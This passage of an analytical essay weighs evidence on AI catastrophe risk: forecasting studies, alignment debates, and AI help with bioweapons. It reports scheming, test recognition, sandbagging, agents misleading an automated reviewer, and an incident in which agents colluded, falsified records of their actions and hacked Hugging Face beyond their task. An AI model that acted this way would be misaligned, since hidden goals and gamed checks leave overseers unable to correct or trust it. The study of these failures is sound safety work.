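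A positive finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, so only a negative one could narrow it. The pair expect to converge because Yael thinks an alarming result is fairly likely, Blake thinks it is less likely, and the compromise between their probabilities gives Blake's view some weight. If Blake shared Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because Yael's current estimate is already the average of the two she might hold later.

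Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. The METR question, which the organizers asked in ten-minute and one-hour versions, was the best at reducing disagreement for 49 of them. The cyberattack question was the best for none, and its median VOD was zero.

### Events that would change more

The next table compares the cyberattack question with six others. Each figure is a median, and the medians in a row may come from different people, so they don't always fit together exactly.

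| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned; skeptics) | Concerned estimate of catastrophe (if yes; if no) | Skeptics' estimate (if yes; if no) | VOD as a share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a breach hurts at least 100 people | 20%; 10% | 21%; 21% | 0.12%; 0.10% | 0% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%; 5% | 2%; 23.82% | 0.10%; 0.10% | −1.95% |
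| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%; 20% | 25%; 25% | 0.75%; 0.19% | 0% |
| The computing needed for top performance on a major AI benchmark falls a hundredfold within a month | 15%; 2% | 32%; 23.06% | 0.30%; 0.10% | +1.43% |
| International agreements halt work on more capable AI for six months | 5%; 3% | 9%; 21.75% | 0.09%; 0.10% | −1.48% |
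| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%; 2% | 40%; 18.89% | 0.20%; 0.12% | +2.11% |
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 22.78% | 1.00%; 0.10% | +5.35% |

The groups respond to different events. Solving alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but wouldn't change the median skeptic's estimate. The median skeptic would be about four times as worried if an extinction-level technology existed as if it didn't, while the median concerned participant would be equally worried either way. Many skeptics had argued that killing everyone is very hard, so evidence that it is getting easier matters to them. Concerned participants may already assume that an advanced AI could find a way.

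The METR finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold. Some concerned participants thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be relieved that testers had caught the problem in time.

Even the events that would change the forecasts most would leave the groups far apart. None of the 37 events would raise the median skeptic's estimate above about 1.5%, and only a solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median below 5%. That would narrow the gap to 1.9 percentage points, but the concerned group's estimate would still be twenty times the skeptics'.

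### Why a solution to alignment has negative VOD

The event would nearly close the gap, but its VOD is negative because both groups think it is unlikely. If it doesn't happen, the concerned group becomes slightly more worried.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, and both see a 5% chance that researchers will find a solution to alignment. If researchers found one, the concerned participant would drop to 2%. If they didn't, the concerned participant would have to rise to about 26.2%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%. The skeptic would stay at 0.1% either way. The gap between the participants is 24.9 points now, and the expected gap is also 24.9 points, the average of a 5% chance of a 1.9-point gap and a 95% chance of a 26.1-point gap.

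These two should expect no change in the gap between their estimates in points. The expected D does change, because D grows faster than that gap as the higher estimate rises. D is 0.628 now, and it would be 0.025 with a solution and 0.666 without one. The weighted average is 0.634, so the VOD is about −0.006, or 1% of the disagreement. For the same reason, the VOD under this measure can't be positive for any question where one person won't change their estimate and both agree on how likely the event is.

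VOD measures what two people should expect from waiting until 2030 to see what happens, so a negative value doesn't mean that alignment is unimportant to the gap. In the thought experiment, the answer is already known, so the estimates for each possible answer are more useful. The gap is 1.9 points if experts agree on a solution to alignment, and 20.9 points whether or not the cyberattacks happen.

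The 2% figure needs some caution. A panel of experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether a solution existed, so part of the drop may reflect that group's confidence in those experts.

### How much the cyber result can support

The cyberattack question was not about the offense-defense balance itself, and either answer would be much less extreme than a balance settled in favor of attackers or defenders. The expensive attacks might use AI only to write convincing emails, and the breach that hurts a hundred people would not need to involve AI. A yes is therefore possible in a world where many serious attempts to break into a power grid still fail. Both groups already expected a no, which would not mean that defenders had won, since hackers could still steal enormous sums as long as they injured fewer than a hundred people.

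Another question was whether an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. A larger cyberattack, as costly as WannaCry and NotPetya combined, could count if AI caused it and the damage happened fast enough. The concerned group's median was 32% if such a disaster happened and 22% if it didn't, while the skeptics' medians were 0.25% and 0.10%. The gap between the groups would therefore be nearly ten points wider after such a disaster, much as a victory for attackers widens it in the first example of Ann and Ben. But the question covered every kind of disaster, so we can't tell how much of the increase has to do with hacking.

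Rosenberg and colleagues also believe that most participants treated each event as news about the world instead of just assuming it had happened. An unchanged estimate could therefore mean that a participant saw no connection, or that they expected governments to respond and this offset worrying evidence about AI's abilities.

Such judgments can be unstable. Participants considered a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast if this happened was 37%. After about an hour on the same question, it was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants spent only ten minutes on the cyberattack question, and the organizers did not collect detailed explanations for those forecasts.

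The organizers also did not ask for estimates in the case where an event fails to happen. They calculated them from the other answers:

- P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / (1 − P(C))

A hasty estimate of any of the three inputs therefore also affects the calculated figure. The organizers discarded 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because the combination of answers was impossible. The organizers also did not ask how estimates would change if several events happened together. A participant might think that cyberattacks hardly matter alone but matter a great deal if AI systems are also pursuing their own goals, and the study could not detect such a view.

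With 11 people in each group, the exact rankings are unreliable too. Rosenberg and colleagues tested them by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 from the same participants, with some people appearing more than once. The concerned group's top few questions kept their places, but the order of many of the skeptics' lower questions was mostly noise. The cyberattack question's rank of 30th out of 37 in the concerned group therefore deserves little weight.

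These weaknesses make the result unreliable for small effects, but they matter less for large ones. A participant who thought hacking was the main route to catastrophe would probably have noticed within ten minutes that the question mattered, so the study gives moderate evidence that few of these 22 people held that view in 2023. It doesn't show what they would say about a complete victory for attackers, or what they think now.

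### The 2023 questions in light of later events

Most of the questions can't have a final answer until 2030, but some recent events bear on them. One question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power in one of several listed ways, including hacking on its own initiative. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like an example of such hacking, but a yes would also require that OpenAI tried to disable the system itself rather than just end the test. The concerned forecasters' median was 30% if the answer was yes and 17.78% if it was no, while the skeptics' medians were 0.20% and 0.12%.

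The same attack would count toward the cyberattack question only if it were among the ten costliest attacks, at least four others on that list also relied on AI, and some breach hurt a hundred people.

The agents left an isolated environment, which is also relevant to the METR question but does not settle it. METR or a similar group would have to conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Avoiding shutdown could involve very different abilities. An AI might rent servers from several companies and start a new copy whenever someone switched one off, or it might break into secure data centers and hide there. A victory for defenders would rule out the break-in but not the rentals, so even the METR question, which did the most to reduce disagreement, is only partly about hacking.

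The five alignment researchers whose opinions mattered so much to the concerned group were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Public statements by Christiano, Soares and Nanda show that they take the danger seriously, but not whether any of them has halved his estimate since 2023. At least one of the three would have to do so for the answer to be yes.

### Questions proposed by experts

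The 37 questions came from one group of participants, who may have overlooked better ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for informative questions more systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for events at successive dates that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the person's revised estimate on each branch. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how it would affect their own estimates.

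They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a direct cause, as extinction. The following questions had the highest average VOI, as a share of the maximum:

| Question | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other basic freedoms | 3.55% |
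| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |

None of the five questions is mainly about cyberattacks, though hacking would count as seeking power. The question about money and votes describes some harm a major cyberattack might do. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or cut off internet access for more than a tenth of its residents for at least three months, even if they did so without hacking.

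These percentages are averages across eight people, so one or two strong reactions can raise them considerably, and they can't be compared directly with the medians from the study of skeptics and concerned participants. A comparison within the later study is safer. McCaslin and colleagues had the same superforecasters rate the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting websites, and the best of those provided only 0.28% of the maximum. Among questions about events up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions.

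A poll that asks only how likely each danger is, like the one of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, can't show whether an expert's estimate of extinction depends on cyberattacks. An expert can be almost certain that hackers will do $100 billion of damage and still think that humanity will easily survive it.

In the interview study, experts favored questions similar to those the concerned participants favored, while superforecasters' choices resembled the skeptics'. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also valued those, but they gave more weight to whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. One of the questions they found most informative was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that had broadly human abilities, passed the best available alignment tests, and was considered aligned by experts.

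## Whether AI systems can be made to pursue the goals we intend

In the forecasting study, a solution to alignment would reassure the concerned group more than any other event, but it would not change the median skeptic's estimate. Pessimists mostly expect catastrophe to come from a capable AI with the wrong goals, and doubt anyone knows how to give it the right ones. Optimists tend to expect developers to solve the problem as they go, or doubt a misaligned AI could kill everyone even if it tried.

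### From rewarded behavior to goals

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then gives it tasks and scores the results. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score depends on what the model does, or appears to do, because nobody can reliably read a goal from the weights. Here, a system has a goal if it chooses actions for their likely results and tries something else when the first attempt fails, whether or not it has feelings or desires.

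Several goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests. The model might end up with the goal of writing programs that work, of passing the tests, or of getting a high score by any means. If the tests are accurate and the model can't tamper with them, all three goals lead it to write working programs and earn the same reward, so the developer can't tell which goal it has. The goals lead to different behavior when a test is broken and no correct program can pass it. If the model's goal is to write working programs, it reports the problem. If its goal is to pass the tests, it writes an incorrect program that passes, and if its goal is a high score, it may look for the file that stores the scores and try to change them.

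The developer can add broken tests to training and reward honest reports. This rules out some bad goals, but only in situations the developer thinks to include and can score correctly. Optimists reply that some goals are more likely than others from the start. A model learns from so much human writing that it already understands well what people mean by a request, so doing what the user meant may be an easy goal for training to reinforce. Pessimists point out that scorers make mistakes. If a scorer rewards a wrong answer in 1% of cases, a model that aims for the score does better in those cases than a model that aims to be right, so training slightly favors the wrong goal.

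### Why different goals lead to the same conflict

A wrong goal might be harmless. For example, a system that cared too much about tidy code would just be annoying. Pessimists rely on instrumental convergence to argue that a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe. This is the idea that systems with very different goals have reasons to take many of the same intermediate steps, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays in operation, controls money and computers, and prevents anyone from changing its goal. Steve Omohundro set out a version of the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom set out another in 2012.

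Suppose an AI system will achieve its goal if the developer leaves it alone and fail if the developer retrains it. If it acts on its real goal during testing, the developer has a 90% chance of noticing and retraining it. If it behaves as the developer wants until people rely on it, that chance falls to 30%. Concealing its goal in this way, which researchers call scheming, raises its chance of success from 10% to 70%. The calculation doesn't depend on what the goal is, so the argument covers many goals. A capable system with a bad goal may therefore do well on tests because it understands what they are for.

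Optimists dispute the argument's assumptions that a system will plan ahead, have a goal that extends beyond the task at hand, and keep that goal across situations. A system that only aims to finish its task gains nothing from surviving afterward, and current models often behave well in one situation and badly in another. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 cites the difficulty researchers have in producing coherently misaligned models, even when they try, as one reason to expect little danger. Pessimists answer that companies want systems that can work alone for days, and that such systems will need to plan and to keep going when something blocks them.

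### One critical try or many small ones

Yudkowsky and Soares worry that developers will no longer be able to learn from failure once AI systems reach some level of ability. Developers can find and fix what went wrong in a system too weak to defeat people, but a failure in one strong enough to defeat everyone is final. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time developers apply them to such a system, even though they will have been tested only on weaker ones. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try.

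Optimists expect many models between today's and one that could defeat everyone, each only a little more capable than the last. Failures should also become more serious gradually, so developers would see small versions of a problem before the large one. Helpful models could run experiments on their successors, search them for flaws and monitor their work. By the time a model could defeat everyone, developers would have years of practice and a lot of help from earlier models.

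The two descriptions are compatible, because even a hundred small steps include a first one at which failure is final. The disagreement between pessimists and optimists depends on whether that step is much like the earlier ones or differs in some way that defeats the methods.

### Access that a system already has

Even if defenders win, a misaligned system still has the access its owner gave it for its work. At an AI company, that work may include writing the company's software and testing its next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm as more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. One danger it assesses is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms slightly across many tasks.

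A company might ask a model to design safety tests for its successor. If the model leaves out the most revealing tests, it has not entered any computer without permission, and even a perfect security system would record only authorized activity. Secure computers can protect the records of what the model did and keep it out of systems it isn't allowed to use, but someone still has to notice that the tests are inadequate.

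If attackers win, solving alignment is not enough either, because thieves can retrain a stolen model.

### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They gave OpenAI's models written principles against deceiving people and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations, which covered more than 180 environments and differed greatly from the training tasks, and counted covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training cut the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. It also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted in it.

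A thirtyfold drop in covert actions on unfamiliar tasks is strong evidence for the optimist's view that training can generalize beyond its examples. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers made models more aware of this, they took fewer covert actions, and when the researchers made them less aware, they took more. The researchers could not rule out that the improvement came partly from the models recognizing tests.

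An average can hide this effect. In an invented example, a model recognizes 92% of tests and acts covertly in 0.1% of those and 4% of the rest. Its average is 0.4%, but its rate in real work, where it has no reason to suspect a test, might be close to 4%. That would still be much lower than 13%. Pessimists worry about a more capable model that recognizes every test, because its score would be almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

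### AI systems as alignment researchers

The optimist's plan also depends on whether current systems can do useful alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small, openly published model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score, read the other agents' results and tried again.

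The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

- share = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This scoring rule made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

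For all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always in longer simulated conversations. The researchers then gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose their own ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favors the agents because only they could revise their methods. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck.

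In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, though Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training. This is close to what optimists envision, in which a weaker system does much of the work of aligning a stronger one.

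A pessimist can accept all of this, because the agents had a reliable score to improve. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that researchers can already measure. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous when people have to judge work they can't properly check. Concealed goals are the hardest problem to score, since a model that hides its goal well gets the same result as a model that has no hidden goal.

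The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans. The monitoring caught them, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Optimists can take this as evidence that oversight works. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't show how well the monitoring would work against a system that was trying hard.

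### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 test was a real case of the broken test in the programming example. It asked agents to break into programs through specified flaws and bring back a piece of hidden data as proof, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

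OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another and began leaving messages on a shared service that they used to install software. They needed only the permissions they already had. Within hours they could produce the proof without completing the task, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

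The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When the attack began, 533 of them had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of those joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Some ruined their own chances of passing to get information for others. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of the agents' own actions, all of them small trials.

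An optimist would blame a badly designed test and point out that the agents had a narrow goal, which was to pass it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer and never mentioned deceiving people. The agents did not find a general way to cheat the scoring system during the period under investigation. Investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, and developers can remove impossible tasks, separate agents better and train against what the investigators found.

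For a pessimist, the incident is worse because the agents' goal was so narrow. Nobody asked them to acquire access, build an organization or tamper with records, but all three were useful for passing, as instrumental convergence predicts. The agents knew the attack was wrong and went ahead anyway. Finnveden and Davidson have discussed whether untrustworthy AI systems would cooperate against people or inform on each other, and in this incident most of them cooperated. But the agents all benefited from the same trick, many of them ran on the same model, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting it, so Davidson's proposal remains untested.

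There is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. They could not run experiments on the main model involved. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded three questions that matter greatly here: how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

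Secure computers would have stopped the break-in but not the planning, since the agents' message board needed no hacking.

### Better test scores and less confidence

OpenAI reported that in alignment tests GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. But the model's reasoning was harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is a serious loss, because most of what investigators know about the agents' motives in July comes from the agents' written reasoning.

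Less than four weeks after that release began, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the new model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model to the public, which is how trial and error should work. But OpenAI had just reported progress on this same problem. A pessimist would conclude that whatever improved GPT-6 did not reliably carry over even to the next version.

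Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in about 2,000 simulated scenarios, and the model made about 85% fewer attempts to exceed its limits than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). The attempts that Anthropic confirmed were minor, and the model reported them itself. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, but acknowledges that its testing still has limits.

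Earlier in 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for previous models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain about the overall danger. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low". Average behavior can improve while uncertainty about rare, severe failures grows, and catastrophe depends mostly on those failures.

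The rating depends on several claims in the August Risk Report. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It also considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere. It bases this last judgment on the combination of its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause trouble, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each reason alone would support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

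Several moderate reasons to believe that a model pursues the intended goals can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail together. Two such reasons are that the model passes current tests and that its predecessors passed theirs, but both might fail if the model is good at hiding its goals. Anthropic lists the related concerns that models may act covertly better, or recognize tests more often, than it believes.

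An outside review had little more evidence to draw on. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined the argument using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

### Whether success carries over to stronger systems

Someone can accept the reassuring results and remain a pessimist. Evan Hubinger, for example, thinks today's models pose little risk but gives a high estimate of the risk over the next ten years. These views are consistent if alignment gets harder as systems become more capable.

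The risk from hidden flaws in AI systems depends heavily on whether developers' methods for finding them keep working as the systems get stronger. Suppose ten more generations of AI lie between today's systems and the strongest ones, and each has a 5% chance of a severe hidden flaw. If developers find none of these flaws, the chance that at least one generation is left with one is about 40%. If they find and fix nine out of ten, it falls to about 5%. If their methods work this well for eight generations and then stop working for the last two, it is about 13%, and most of that comes from the last two. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree about every result from the first eight generations and still disagree about the total risk, because they expect different results from the last two.

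There is some evidence that methods carry over to larger or more capable models. The methods Chen and colleagues found also worked on larger models, and Sonnet 5 could help with a model slightly more capable than itself. But these are modest steps. A model 4.7 times the size of a very small one is still small, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

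Pessimists have three reasons to expect the methods to fail later. A stronger system will recognize more tests. It will also do work that people can't check, so scorers will reward more mistakes. And it will have options that weaker systems never had, including taking control, and nobody can safely test for that by giving it a real chance to do so. Anthropic itself warns that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

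Optimists answer that the people checking AI systems will have stronger tools too. People don't have to understand a superhuman system unaided if slightly weaker systems that they have already checked can help. But if people trust one of these helpers by mistake, it might approve a flawed successor. Alignment might also progress more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents got an answer after about 30 minutes of training, while harder failures might show up only after a system has worked for days. Developers would then have time for far fewer rounds of trial and error with each new generation.

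Present evidence favors optimists on whether training can change a system's behavior, which it clearly can, by a lot. The evidence is much less conclusive about whether the change reaches the system's goals. We can't tell from the low rates in tests or the attack on Hugging Face what a system would do if it could permanently escape correction.

### Findings that would move each side

More good scores on familiar tests should move a pessimist only slightly, because a well-aligned system and one skilled at hiding its goals would both produce them. In a better test, researchers would plant hidden goals in some capable models and ask investigators to identify which ones. If the investigators succeeded nearly every time, even with models that knew about the investigation and tried to defeat it, pessimists would have good reason to lower their estimates of the risk. Evidence that models behave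 equally well when they can't tell a test from real work, or that an alignment method keeps working through several generations of models without repair, would also be good reason to do so.

Optimists should worry more if a model concealed the same goal for months, in many different situations, while passing its developer's audits. Agents that deceived people to avoid retraining, without having been given an impossible task, would also be stronger evidence than the July incident. If several new models in a row had problems that their developers had fixed in earlier models, that would count against trial and error, which is why the cause of GPT-6.1's failure matters.

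Investigators could get some of this evidence from past incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether specific training runs caused such misbehavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. If investigators traced the July attack to rewards for cheating on impossible tasks, the next step would be to test agents trained without those rewards. The results would support the optimists if these agents stopped cheating even on new kinds of impossible tasks, and the pessimists if they stopped only on the kinds their developer had fixed.

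## How much AI helps someone make a biological weapon

Even if developers solved alignment, AI could contribute to a catastrophe because someone could take a stolen or openly published model, remove its safeguards and give it their own goal. The usual example is a biological weapon. People who disagree about how severe this danger is may be answering different questions: how much AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, how many people a successful attack would kill, and whether any attack could end humanity.

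Let A be the number of serious attempts in a year, s the chance that each one succeeds, d the average number of deaths from a success, and e the chance that a success ends humanity. When the chances are small:

- expected deaths per year = A × s × d
- yearly chance of extinction ≈ A × s × e

AI that helps people make biological weapons raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. It may also raise the number of attempts, if more people try once success looks likely. Someone can believe that AI will multiply the chance of success by ten and still be optimistic about extinction risk, as long as they think the chance that a successful attack would cause extinction is close to zero.

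### Where each side expects the bottleneck

An attacker needs knowledge, laboratory skill, a way to produce the weapon and a way to release it. Few people dispute that AI helps with knowledge. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that a language model speeds up research and planning, but argues that the remaining work is physical and depends on years of practice. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing many times. Such skill is called tacit knowledge because its owner can't fully write it down. If lack of this skill is the main obstacle, a better source of written advice won't remove it.

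Olvera also points out that the probabilities of completing each step multiply. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance, so help with a few steps leaves the odds very low. This is true, but the same multiplication can support a pessimist's case. If AI raised every step from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 8.2%, about ten times as high. If it made two steps certain without helping with the other five, the chance would be 3.1%, four times as high. Optimists will emphasize that even 8.2% is low and pessimists that it is a tenfold increase, and which matters more depends on how many people try.

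So far, very few people have made a biological weapon. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit on long-term risks, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks attacks are rare because few people have both the skill and the motive, and he fears that AI will supply the missing expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

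### The trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on laboratory skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers' nonprofit, Active Site, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants or gave them written procedures. Their tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

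The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through almost every intermediate step. After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes a small reduction in success, no effect and more than a doubling.

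Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the main result, because only about 6% of people finished. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is therefore strong evidence against an enormous effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

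The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and they did nothing like large-scale production or release. A real attempt would be harder, which supports the optimists' view. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The result surprised people partly because models already did so well on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The need for tacit knowledge would explain why this ability did not help novices much. Consistent with that explanation, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show a technique.

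*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that using the wrong materials was another cause. The researchers, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. On one of the core tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. But many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those, and only 29 people ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The lower figure had made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

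The people with workable plans may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so we can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. But much of the failure came before hands-on skill mattered, and the bad advice had often come from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written questions.

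Novices also don't make full use of a model's abilities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22%, novices with language models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Someone who knows little biology may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they are better at asking questions and judging answers.

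The same review cites an experiment in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based biology tasks. That is a much larger effect than Active Site found in the laboratory. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the experiment, notes that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated such a trial as yet to be done. An optimist can fairly say that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. But to say the same of current models, the optimist has to assume that better advice would make little difference, which the notebooks give some reason to doubt.

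### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to choose safeguards without waiting for a trial of each new model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's CB-2 judgment, explains that the company asks whether a model can replace expert researchers or considerably speed up their work.

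In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It called the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 the same way.

The CB-1 decision seems to conflict with the Active Site trial, since many of the trial's participants were the kind of people CB-1 describes. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and a similar share came from science or technology fields. But the CB-1 decision concerned models a year newer than those in the trial, and it is partly a precaution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help such people, not because they had shown that the models would.

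Less outside evidence supports the CB-2 decision. MCNAIR asks Anthropic to develop new tests with other organizations, run larger trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments.

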